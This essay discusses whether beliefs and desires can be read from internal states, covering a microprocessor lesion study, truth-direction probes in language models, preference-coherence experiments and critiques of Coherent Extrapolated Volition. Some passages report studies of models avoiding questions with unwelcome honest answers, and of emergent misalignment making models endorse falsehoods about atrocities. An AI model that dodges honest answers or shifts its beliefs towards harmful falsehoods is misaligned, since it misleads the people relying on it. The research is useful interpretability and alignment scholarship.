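Nobody can yet record every neuron in a human brain, so Fred's beliefs and desires might be hard to find only because we lack data. We can check this on a computer chip or a language model, because we can read every internal state.

### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as though it were a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had removed the casing from one of these chips, photographed it under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. The simulation they built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the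 console's original games.

Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the microprocessor and treated the games as three kinds of behaviour. They applied the analyses that neuroscientists routinely use on brains. Because engineers understand this chip completely, Jonas and Kording could compare the results with how it actually works, which nobody can do with a brain.

The correct explanation of how the chip works is standard material for electrical engineering students. The chip runs every game as a long series of simple steps. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, switches on the circuit that adds, stores the result in a small internal memory called a register, and reads the next instruction.

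Neuroscientists often try to learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong without it. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 1,565 made no difference to any. Some of the others were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, when they actually carry out simple operations such as addition.

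Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed something on the screen, as some neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex follow the value of a juice. In a few transistors, activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. They know from the chip's design that none of their five examples is directly related to brightness. The activity and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved between stages. Hayden and Niv had a similar worry about neurons that seem to encode value.

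Other analyses came closer. One tested whether activity in one region of the chip predicted later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

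More data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, since they had all of it. Their analyses did not provide a way to get from transistors to the level at which the chip adds numbers and follows instructions. They say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had thought of it. Similarly, the observer of Dennett's chess-playing grid had to supply the idea of chess.

Even the engineers' description of the chip doesn't include the rules of Donkey Kong or the player's aim of climbing past the barrels. These come from a program that the chip reads from a cartridge. To find them, an observer would have to move to a higher level of description and guess that certain numbers in memory stand for a man, a barrel and a ladder.

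The analogy with brains has limits, many of which Jonas and Kording point out. They applied the methods in a fairly simple form, and only while the games were starting up, because the simulation was too slow to play them. Removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had just repeated a single sum. Brains evolved, and their regions may be specialised in ways that suit these methods better. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one kind of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. The experiment is good evidence that complete data and standard methods may not be enough to understand a system. It does not show that better methods would fail, and it is not evidence about beliefs and desires in particular, since the chip has none.

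### Reading truth from activations

Language models are a closer comparison, because they answer questions about the world and nobody designed their internal workings by hand. A model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before predicting the next word. A fairly small model might have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in the list at each layer.

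We could measure Fred's confidence by offering him bets, but this works only because he wants the prize. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it is unclear whether a model would care about money. They recommend looking inside the model instead, since researchers can read and alter every activation and reset the model's memory between questions.

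The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives the activations but not the sentence that produced them. To train one, researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the end of each. They then search for a set of weights, *w*, that separates the two groups. If the activations are *h*, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

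*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …))

In a model with only two activations, two true statements might produce (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two false ones (1, 3) and (2, 4). If a probe has weights of 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones, so the probe gives the true statements an 88% probability of being true and the false ones 12%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if statements further along it tend to be true.

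Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No", and relied on the fact that exactly one of the answers must be right. If *p*⁺ is the probe's probability for the first answer and *p*⁻ its probability for the second, the method searches for weights that minimise

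[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by giving everything 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01 on the second term, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

Values of 0.1 and 0.9 also score 0.01, so a probe that labelled every truth false and every falsehood true would satisfy the formula equally well. Somebody still has to say which end of the direction means "true". Anna's choices of cake likewise didn't determine the sign of her rewards. Other properties also reverse between a statement and its denial. The method removes the most obvious one, the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the next most prominent may not be knowledge either.

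### What the early probes had found

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argued that probes of this kind had not found beliefs. They tested classifiers that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on ordinary statements, and the classifiers failed on the same statements with a "not" added. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the claim that Paris is not in France. The classifiers had probably learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

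Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models can have beliefs. They reject the sceptical argument that a model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. They say this argument confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, and tracking the truth was one of the ways they managed it. A model might similarly represent which statements are true because this helps it predict text.

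Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark soon reported better results, with truth directions that worked across subjects and on negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked these results by comparing them with those of a classifier that used only the wording. In one test, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The wording-only classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Truth seems to be the only thing the two sets of statements have in common.

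Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another also transferred badly to statements with "smaller than". The true training statements all put the larger number first, and a probe that learned this shortcut would get every "smaller than" statement wrong. The wording classifier scored 0.00 on this test. The probe for a model with 13 billion parameters scored only 0.07, and the probe for one with 70 billion scored 0.55.

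Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, help explain the trouble with "not". They trained a probe at every layer of a model and measured how often it scored a true statement higher than a false one (50% is chance). In some early layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on statements of that kind and almost always wrong on negated ones. Their scores seemed to reflect the association between Paris and France, regardless of the "not". By the middle layers, the same training produced probes that worked on both kinds of statement. Researchers who each studied a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

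After the failure of the first probes, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting a representation as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model could be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
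- **Use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

The more fully a representation meets these criteria, the more useful it is to call it a belief. This account is close to the storage view of belief that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend, but it adds a practical test of whether the concept helps us understand the system. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) instead uses a behavioural standard, adapted from Schwitzgebel, by which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked.

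Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that shifting a model's activations along a truth direction made its answers more truthful, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could find no separate part for each belief in the network they trained on sixteen sentences. A language model may likewise have no separate part for the fact about Paris, but it might still mark the sentence as true when it reads it. An AI could then discover what the model believed by presenting it with statements, though it could not list the beliefs by inspecting the model when it isn't running.

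### Changing the wording, the topic and the conversation

Recent tests suggest that the mark is clear for simple facts in familiar words and less reliable elsewhere. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, using unusual word order and translating them into French and Spanish. The less familiar the result looked to a model, the worse the probes separated true from false. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on the altered statements, so old probes failing on new wording cannot fully explain the decline. It appeared even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

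Knowledge of marketing and sociology was less sensitive to rewording than knowledge of history, and the amount of training text on each topic did not explain the difference.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes "honesty directions" that scored almost perfectly on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance. The experiment used models trained on wrong answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary models.

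Probes also do worse on harder statements, even when the subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues asked models to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities ranked true statements above false ones only 57% of the time on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists did so 82% of the time, so the model's activations did contain the information, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

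Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction, and for simple facts the old and new directions were almost at right angles. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that the models encode truth in a more complicated way that a single direction would miss.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles some of these results by arguing that models have both general truth directions and domain-specific ones. This is plausible, and it means a probe can work well on many subjects and still fail without warning on a new one.

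A conversation can reverse how a model's activations separate true answers from false ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told a model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The activations for true and false answers to new questions then swapped places along the supposed truth direction. Perhaps the probe had been detecting the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that if the true answer is always the one the situation calls for in the training examples, those examples cannot be used to tell which of the two a probe detects.

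Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary questions and opposite-day questions together, so that it would have to track factual truth. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After this, the probe rated false answers to questions about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero, but its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%.

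Lampinen and colleagues think the model is more likely to be playing a role than to have started believing in chakras. If it did believe in them, its beliefs would be very unstable. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a reason to distinguish belief from role-play. A belief is defective if it is false, but not every representation has to be true. For example, an actor can keep track of what Hamlet thinks without believing it.

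*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having models play characters such as Darwin. The researchers scored statements that people in the character's time accepted but that are now known to be false, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training a model on 300 answers in character raised these scores by only 0.05, even though the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. When asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model maintained the false claims only 14% of the time.

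Other kinds of training had deeper effects. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the false claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In one of these models, the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. So a model can say the same false thing because it is playing a character or because its representation of the facts has changed, and a probe can help tell which.

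These results seem more reassuring than Lampinen's, but the two groups measured different things. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a bare statement. Lampinen and colleagues read them as the model processed a yes-or-no answer in the middle of a conversation, where the role it was playing may matter more. Lampinen's group also found that the same change to a model's activations could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A model may therefore use the same representation differently in different contexts.

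Probes and answers sometimes disagree outside role-play too. Work by Kevin Liu and others, cited by Poulis and colleagues, describes several such cases and finds that the probe is often more reliable when the model is uncertain. The probe might reveal the model's belief on Herrmann and Levinstein's approach, whereas the behavioural standard counts the answer as the belief, provided the model gives it consistently. We faced the same choice with Juliet, who sincerely says one thing and acts as if she believed another, and we still face it when we can read every activation.

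### Whether models have consistent preferences

Language models also choose between options. Experimenters can clear a model's memory after each choice to keep one answer from influencing the next, which was a concern for Ariely and colleagues when they tested business students.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The choices of more capable models fitted a utility function better and showed stronger preferences, which suggests that a model's preferences become more definite as its abilities grow.

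In the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that trivial changes in a question's format can shift the values models express. Haller and colleagues cite similar findings on political surveys, where small variations completely changed a model's opinions.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required models to do the tasks they chose, to avoid relying only on what the models said. They tested 20 models from ten companies. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions from a set of 200 and then answered the one it picked. In another, it chose between two pieces of professional work, such as a task in engineering or in real estate. The experimenters stopped this work early to save money, but the models did not know in advance that they would.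 In a third, the model chose between a short and a long version of the same task.

Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also tended to prefer questions that called for abstract reflection over practical ones from real people, which Wang and colleagues call a preference for leisure.

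To measure consistency, they counted how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random between each pair would do this a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycling.

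Some models tended to pick an option based on whether it came first or second. To allow for this when estimating the models' preferences, Wang and colleagues added a term for position to the formula for Anna's noisy choices. If two options are equally good, a model without this bias picks each half the time, but some models would pick the one in their favoured position at least 76% of the time.

The count of cycles used the raw choices, so a bias towards one position could create cycles by itself. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

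Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That makes sense for testing whether someone could exploit a model with a money pump. But a model that always takes the first option has no circular ranking, and may have no ranking at all. Some of the improvement with capability may occur only because the layout of the question affects better models less.

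These studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Mazeika's and Wang's coherence tests check whether a model's answers fit a single ranking. Khan and colleagues tested whether the answers stay the same when the question is presented differently. A model could rank three outcomes A, B, C in one format and C, B, A in another without producing a cycle in either. Similarly, the students who priced wine by their social security numbers gave arbitrary prices but still ordered the wines consistently.

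The stability of a model's choices also depends on the options. Wang's models often chose between very different questions, and the difference between the most and least popular categories was typically large enough for the favourite to win 97% of the time. A change of wording is unlikely to reverse a preference that strong. Models may be closer to indifferent on survey questions about values, so that small changes in format affect their answers more.

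Requiring models to do the work is an improvement, but it may not give them the stake that money gives a student choosing between bets. Most students would rather have more money, but we do not know whether a long task is a burden to a model, and Wang and colleagues accept that the amount of text it has to write may be a poor measure of effort. Their evidence for leisure is stronger because it comes from two sources. They let the models write freely, wrote questions that would elicit similar essays, and found that the models chose those questions too. But when they also gave the models tools, different models did very different things.

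The results do not yet settle how coherent models are overall. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Khurram Yamin and others (2026) that also examined choices rather than statements and found only moderate coherence.

### How far this applies to people

The researchers in all these experiments already knew some of the answers. Jonas and Kording knew the design of the chip, and the people who trained probes knew which cities are in France. An AI that examined Fred's brain could use similar facts to look for his beliefs, since he presumably has true beliefs about most everyday things. It could then apply what it had learned to his belief about the diamond, which is false, but this assumes that his brain marks guesses about boxes in the same way as facts about cities.

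There is no equivalent list of desires for any mind, however completely we can read it. To train a probe on a thousand things that Fred is known to want, we would have to rely on what he says or chooses, and those are the sources that need checking.

The instability found in language models is harder to generalise to people. A model learns from text by millions of authors and can take on almost any character, so it is unsurprising that a few pages of conversation can reverse its answers about chakras. Most people do not change their worldview so easily, and their desires depend on bodies, relationships and memories that last from one conversation to the next. These might give a person a more stable structure than any probe has found in a model.

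But a person's brain may be harder to read in other respects. Experimenters can ask a model the same question a thousand times, wiping its memory each time, and can alter any activation to see what changes. Even so, they disagree about whether models have beliefs and how consistent models' preferences are. Better methods will probably resolve some of this disagreement. The rest depends on what we count as a belief or a preference, and a better scan of Fred's brain wouldn't settle that.

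## What happens to extrapolation if the concepts are unstable

CEV would change Fred in several ways, from having him know more to having him grow up further with other people, and each change relies on a different psychological concept. One of these concepts could be unstable while the others still work.

### One operation at a time

To work out what Fred would want if he knew more, the AI has to change one of his beliefs and keep his desires fixed. This was easy in the earlier diamond example, but Yudkowsky also imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B. This Fred won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. The AI could still correct the belief, but Fred may be holding on to it because of something he values, such as loyalty to whoever told him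 about box A.

New knowledge can also remove a desire. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Alexander Kruel points out that you wouldn't watch a film if you already knew it. An AI that gave a simulated version of you full knowledge of the film might conclude that you don't want to see it. A commenter replied that the AI should ask the informed version what the uninformed one ought to want, since people often recommend films they have no wish to see again. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a similar test, in which what is good for a person is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want. This solves the problem of the film, but the informed self has to judge what is good for someone with different desires.

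Extrapolating what someone would want if they thought faster requires a line between reasoning and a change of character. In Yudkowsky's example, you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, you would find a simpler way, using three ropes and a teddy bear. You want the banana throughout, so the extra thought is plainly reasoning. But he also imagines asking Fred, here a hunter-gatherer, how to program a safe AI. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks different versions of Fred would probably write different AIs, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them.

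A real case falls somewhere between these two. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities and utilities from choices, first responded to a pair of problems from Maurice Allais. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These answers broke his own axioms, so he rewrote the options as a lottery with 100 tickets:

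| Ticket | $500,000 for certain | The gamble | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option Savage took, so he ignored them. That left the same choice in both problems, which was whether to give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, changed his second answer, and said that he seemed to have corrected an error.

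The axioms required Savage to change one of his answers, but they didn't determine which. He decided by considering what he preferred in a third choice. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it led him to the only correct answer. If he had trusted his second answer more, he could have changed the first and been just as consistent. An AI that simulated Savage thinking for another week would learn which answer he settled on, but not whether he had discovered a preference or formed one.

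The AI needs to know people's second-order desires, their desires about what to desire, to find out what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's example, the Fred who hates Steve hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI finds that his wish to stop hating would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. The AI has to separate the wish from the false belief that came with it. Another believer might lose the wish along with the belief.

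Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old's mind does not contain a direction for growing up. The idea that infants are destined to become ordinary human adults comes from their genes and their parents. An AI that extrapolated only what an infant wants might produce an extremely capable infant. Adults have more views about how they would like to develop, but the AI must still choose the circumstances in which they do so. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, so it has to decide what company you would keep.

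### A smoker described four ways

Suppose that Ruth smokes 20 cigarettes a day and wrongly believes that this hardly affects her health. The AI knows that smoking at this rate for 40 years will cost her ten years of life, or 18 minutes per cigarette:

5,256,000 minutes / (40 × 365 × 20 cigarettes) = 18 minutes

The AI asks what Ruth would want if she knew this. Its answer depends on which of her attitudes it treats as desires.

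The AI could start from Ruth's choices. Cigarettes cost 75p each. From how much she cuts down when the price rises, the AI works out that the first cigarette of the day is worth £2.70 to her and each later one is worth 10p less. She stops at 20 because the twentieth is worth 80p and a twenty-first would be worth only 70p. Suppose other choices, such as how much extra she pays for a safer car, imply that she values an hour of life at £3. The 18 minutes of life she loses to each cigarette are then worth 90p. If she knew the facts, she would add that 90p to the 75p price and stop after eleven, because the twelfth is worth less to her than the total of £1.65.

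The AI could instead start from what Ruth wants in Berridge and Robinson's sense, which is closer to craving. Her craving depends on coffee, the sight of other smokers and how long ago she last smoked. Learning about the 18 minutes probably wouldn't change it much, so the AI would keep supplying 20 cigarettes a day.

If the AI started from what the smoker likes, it would find that she enjoys only the cigarette after dinner. It would give her that one, provided the pleasure was worth losing 18 minutes of later life, and look for something to relieve her discomfort at missing the others.

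Finally, the AI could start from what Ruth endorses when she thinks about it. She believes she should stay healthy for her children and has put up with her craving only because she thought it was harmless. If she knew the facts, she would want to stop smoking altogether and be free of the craving.

CEV would favour this last description, because it gives weight to the people we wish we were. But what someone endorses can also vary. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if asked in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Ruth might similarly condemn smoking when she wakes up coughing and defend it over drinks with friends. The AI would have to decide which counts as her considered view.

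The AI could learn a good deal about each of Ruth's attitudes from neuroscience, but perhaps not which of them to extrapolate. Muehlhauser once debated this online. He had argued that the neurons that encode value in their firing rates can't assign a value to the objective intensity of a stimulus, such as the voltage of an electric shock, because the senses discard that information. He thought this constrained theories of human motivation. A reader replied that the brain has access to such information in other forms, so people's motives could still refer to it.

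The reader also objected to calling the firing "value", suggesting that perhaps people should edit it out of themselves, as they might edit out pain. The reader thought that whether we want something, in the scientific sense, is largely unrelated to whether we should pursue it, and that words like "want" make the two questions sound alike. Muehlhauser answered that he was using the words as neuroscientists do and intended to get the description right before considering what an AI should do. The reader accepted this but still doubted that the description would help.

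Both seem partly right about a case like Ruth's. Measuring her craving couldn't show that it deserves less weight than her considered view, but it could show that the craving doesn't respond to facts about health. An AI that didn't know this might expect the craving to fade once she learned those facts.

### The agent inside

Behavioural economists have a similar problem. They know irrelevant details affect people's choices, but many still want to judge policies by what people prefer. So they try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. For example, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer a person's beliefs from his bets, replace the false ones with accurate ones, and calculate what he would have chosen, as CEV does for Fred.

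Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they affect behaviour. Economists use psychology to explain the distortions, but they assume the inner agent is rational.

To test this picture, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe in a cafeteria. Offered cake and fruit, he chooses whichever is displayed more prominently. According to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, a bad decision is one that someone would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore also imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like Joe.

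SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he will still feel drawn to whichever is better displayed, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it.

If a rational person must have a settled ranking, SuperReasoner could adopt one, arbitrarily if necessary, but it would be odd to say that this ranking had been hidden in Joe. An AI that brought Joe fruit on this basis would be following a decision that only an imaginary person had made.

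Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking. Such thinking probably evolved to support older, automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. Muehlhauser was tempted by a similar idea when he considered identifying his values with the brain's planning system.

They also criticise a method that Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed for doctors. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments inconsistently. The doctor fits a model in which people overweight or underweight some probabilities and are especially averse to losses, then removes these supposed biases and follows the preferences that remain. But people who give Allais's pair of answers know the probabilities, because the question states them,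 so choosing as if they had misjudged the chances doesn't show that they did.

Infante and colleagues would accept this method, which they call regularisation. The doctor needs consistent preferences to make a decision, so she adjusts the data to fit a model, without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along. An AI could do the same with Ruth, but it could not tell her it had discovered what she really wanted.

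The critique doesn't apply to every mistake. Some households pay more than they need to for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no such ranking for the coffee mugs in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it is unclear which valuation is wrong.

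Hausman denied that preference purification needs an inner rational agent. In his example, a woman who cares about her health goes on sugar binges and regrets them immediately. We can say that she would not binge if she were fully rational, without supposing there is a rational agent inside her. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

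His example is convincing because the woman's regret, her knowledge and her general concern for her health all support the same conclusion. Joe has no comparable attitudes that would settle the choice between cake and fruit. The woman's case therefore shows that an AI can correct some choices without finding an inner agent, but not that it can correct all of them.

### A standpoint on every possible life

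One theory holds that what is good for you is what you would want if you were fully informed. Loeb (1995) attributes its lasting appeal to two intuitions, roughly that what is good for you should be able to motivate you and that you judge better when you know more. He nevertheless concludes that we should reject the theory.

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the ideal behind extrapolation as a bird's-eye view of our possible lives that includes what it would be like to live them. A description of a life is unlikely to tell us what living it is like. For example, you might have to become a nun to know what it is like to be one.

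Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because one person could not acquire all this knowledge and then use it to compare lives. Suppose the AI lets a simulated Ruth live as a share trader and then as a nun. She will enter the convent remembering the money and the freedom, so she won't learn what it is like for a nun who has never known anything else. If she is a nun first, she will experience trading as a former nun.

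The AI could wipe Ruth's memory between lives and restore all the memories at the end. She would then have to weigh them from some point of view, and the nun, the trader and the original Ruth might each judge them differently. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations this theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A nun's devotion, for instance, may depend on having given up every other life.

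Rosati asks what sort of person could occupy such a standpoint. What you can appreciate depends on your character, so someone who could appreciate every possible life might need incompatible traits. Acquiring the information would also change Ruth, and it is unclear why the actual Ruth should accept the judgement of the person she became. Railton's test doesn't avoid this problem, because an adviser also needs a point of view.

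These objections are strongest against the demand for full information, which CEV does not always need. Ruth, for example, can learn about the 18 minutes without living as a nun. But CEV also aims to anticipate large changes in people's moral views, and a few facts would not be enough for that. The AI would also need to decide what the person should learn and experience, and in what order.

The hunter-gatherer in Kruel's post, who might have come to love mathematics in another life, would go through the same kind of large change. Kruel asks how much of such a change comes from pursuing old goals more intelligently and how much is a side effect of education. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Someone who tends to cooperate might start betraying people after studying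 game theory. Studying it may have helped him pursue the goals he already had, or it may have removed one of them.

One commenter thought that such a person had confused himself. If he cares about not exploiting the other player, game theory gives him no reason to stop caring. Another commenter said that dependence on many circumstances is "not absence of a fact" and only makes the problem harder, because the answer has to cover each case. The AI could ask which general principles the hunter-gatherer would want to use to decide what to do in different circumstances.

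This reply is right that sensitivity to circumstances does not make a question meaningless. Whether water is liquid depends on temperature and pressure, but the question has an answer once both are specified. There is presumably also a fact about what the hunter-gatherer would want after ten years of studying mathematics, and another about what he would want after ten years as chief. But the AI has to choose one of these futures or combine them, and a complete list of facts about them would not determine how it should do so. If it asks the man for principles, his answer will depend on the life he has led so far.

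### Declining to guess

When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and says that programmers must not force an answer in that case.

This is a sensible precaution, but the AI might not recognise when to use it, because it would measure spread within only one method of extrapolation. An AI that relied on Ruth's choices could confidently predict 11 cigarettes, and one that relied on her craving could confidently predict 20. Muddle would reveal some of the conflict, because Ruth complains when she has no cigarettes and might regret smoking if she knew the facts. But Joe would be content with either cake or fruit, so nothing would alert the AI that he had no settled preference. The same is true of the students who priced wine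 by their social security numbers and then gave consistent answers.

The AI could extrapolate Ruth in all four ways and count any disagreement as spread. Yudkowsky does allow programmers to try more than one plausible definition of "want", but for nearly the opposite purpose. If the first definition produces no coherent answer for humanity, they may look for another that does. His conditions include trying only a few definitions and having a human "Last Judge" check the result.

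Applying this method to one person would be risky. Ruth's craving may be the most stable thing about her, so an AI looking for a coherent answer might settle on it.

Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should need much stronger evidence to do something than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

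The rule limits the harm a strange extrapolation can do, but it does not make inaction neutral. If the AI leaves Ruth alone, she will go on smoking 20 cigarettes a day, just as she would if it served her craving. People who think she has a right to make her own mistakes may accept this, but they are judging how to treat someone with conflicting wants, and they need to defend that judgement separately.

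### Running the person forward

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could simulate Ruth with new information and time to think, and listen to what she says. The AI might then not need to sort her mind into beliefs and desires. This is probably CEV's best defence, because people learn things and change their minds whichever theory of belief is correct.

But the AI still has to decide how to upgrade the simulated Ruth. A doctor could tell her about the 18 minutes, she could watch a film about a dying smoker, or the AI could edit her memory so that she seems always to have known. She might respond differently to each method. The order in which she learns things may also matter, and even ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 different orders.

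Measuring how much the extrapolated verdicts vary would be useful. The AI could simulate telling a smoker the relevant facts in thousands of different orders and ways, and trust a verdict that she reached in nearly all of the simulations. If she gave up smoking in 95% of them, it would hardly matter which theory of desire we preferred.

The AI would still have to exclude threats, hypnosis and drugs, since these can also change what Ruth says she wants. The simulation can predict the effect of each, but it can't show which count as helping her learn. The drug that would make Fred fond of box B raised the same problem.

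Yudkowsky also mentions that quantum randomness makes a perfect simulation impossible, so the AI can predict only a range of outcomes. He adds that a detailed enough simulation might be a person, and that if the AI used a cruder model to avoid this, its predictions might be systematically biased.

### Letting the answer rewrite the question

Yudkowsky does not expect programmers to define volition perfectly. Their first definition only has to work well enough for the AI to ask which definition people would prefer, which it can then adopt. The AI also asks which of a person's desires should count. For instance, an extrapolated Ruth could decide whether to include her craving.

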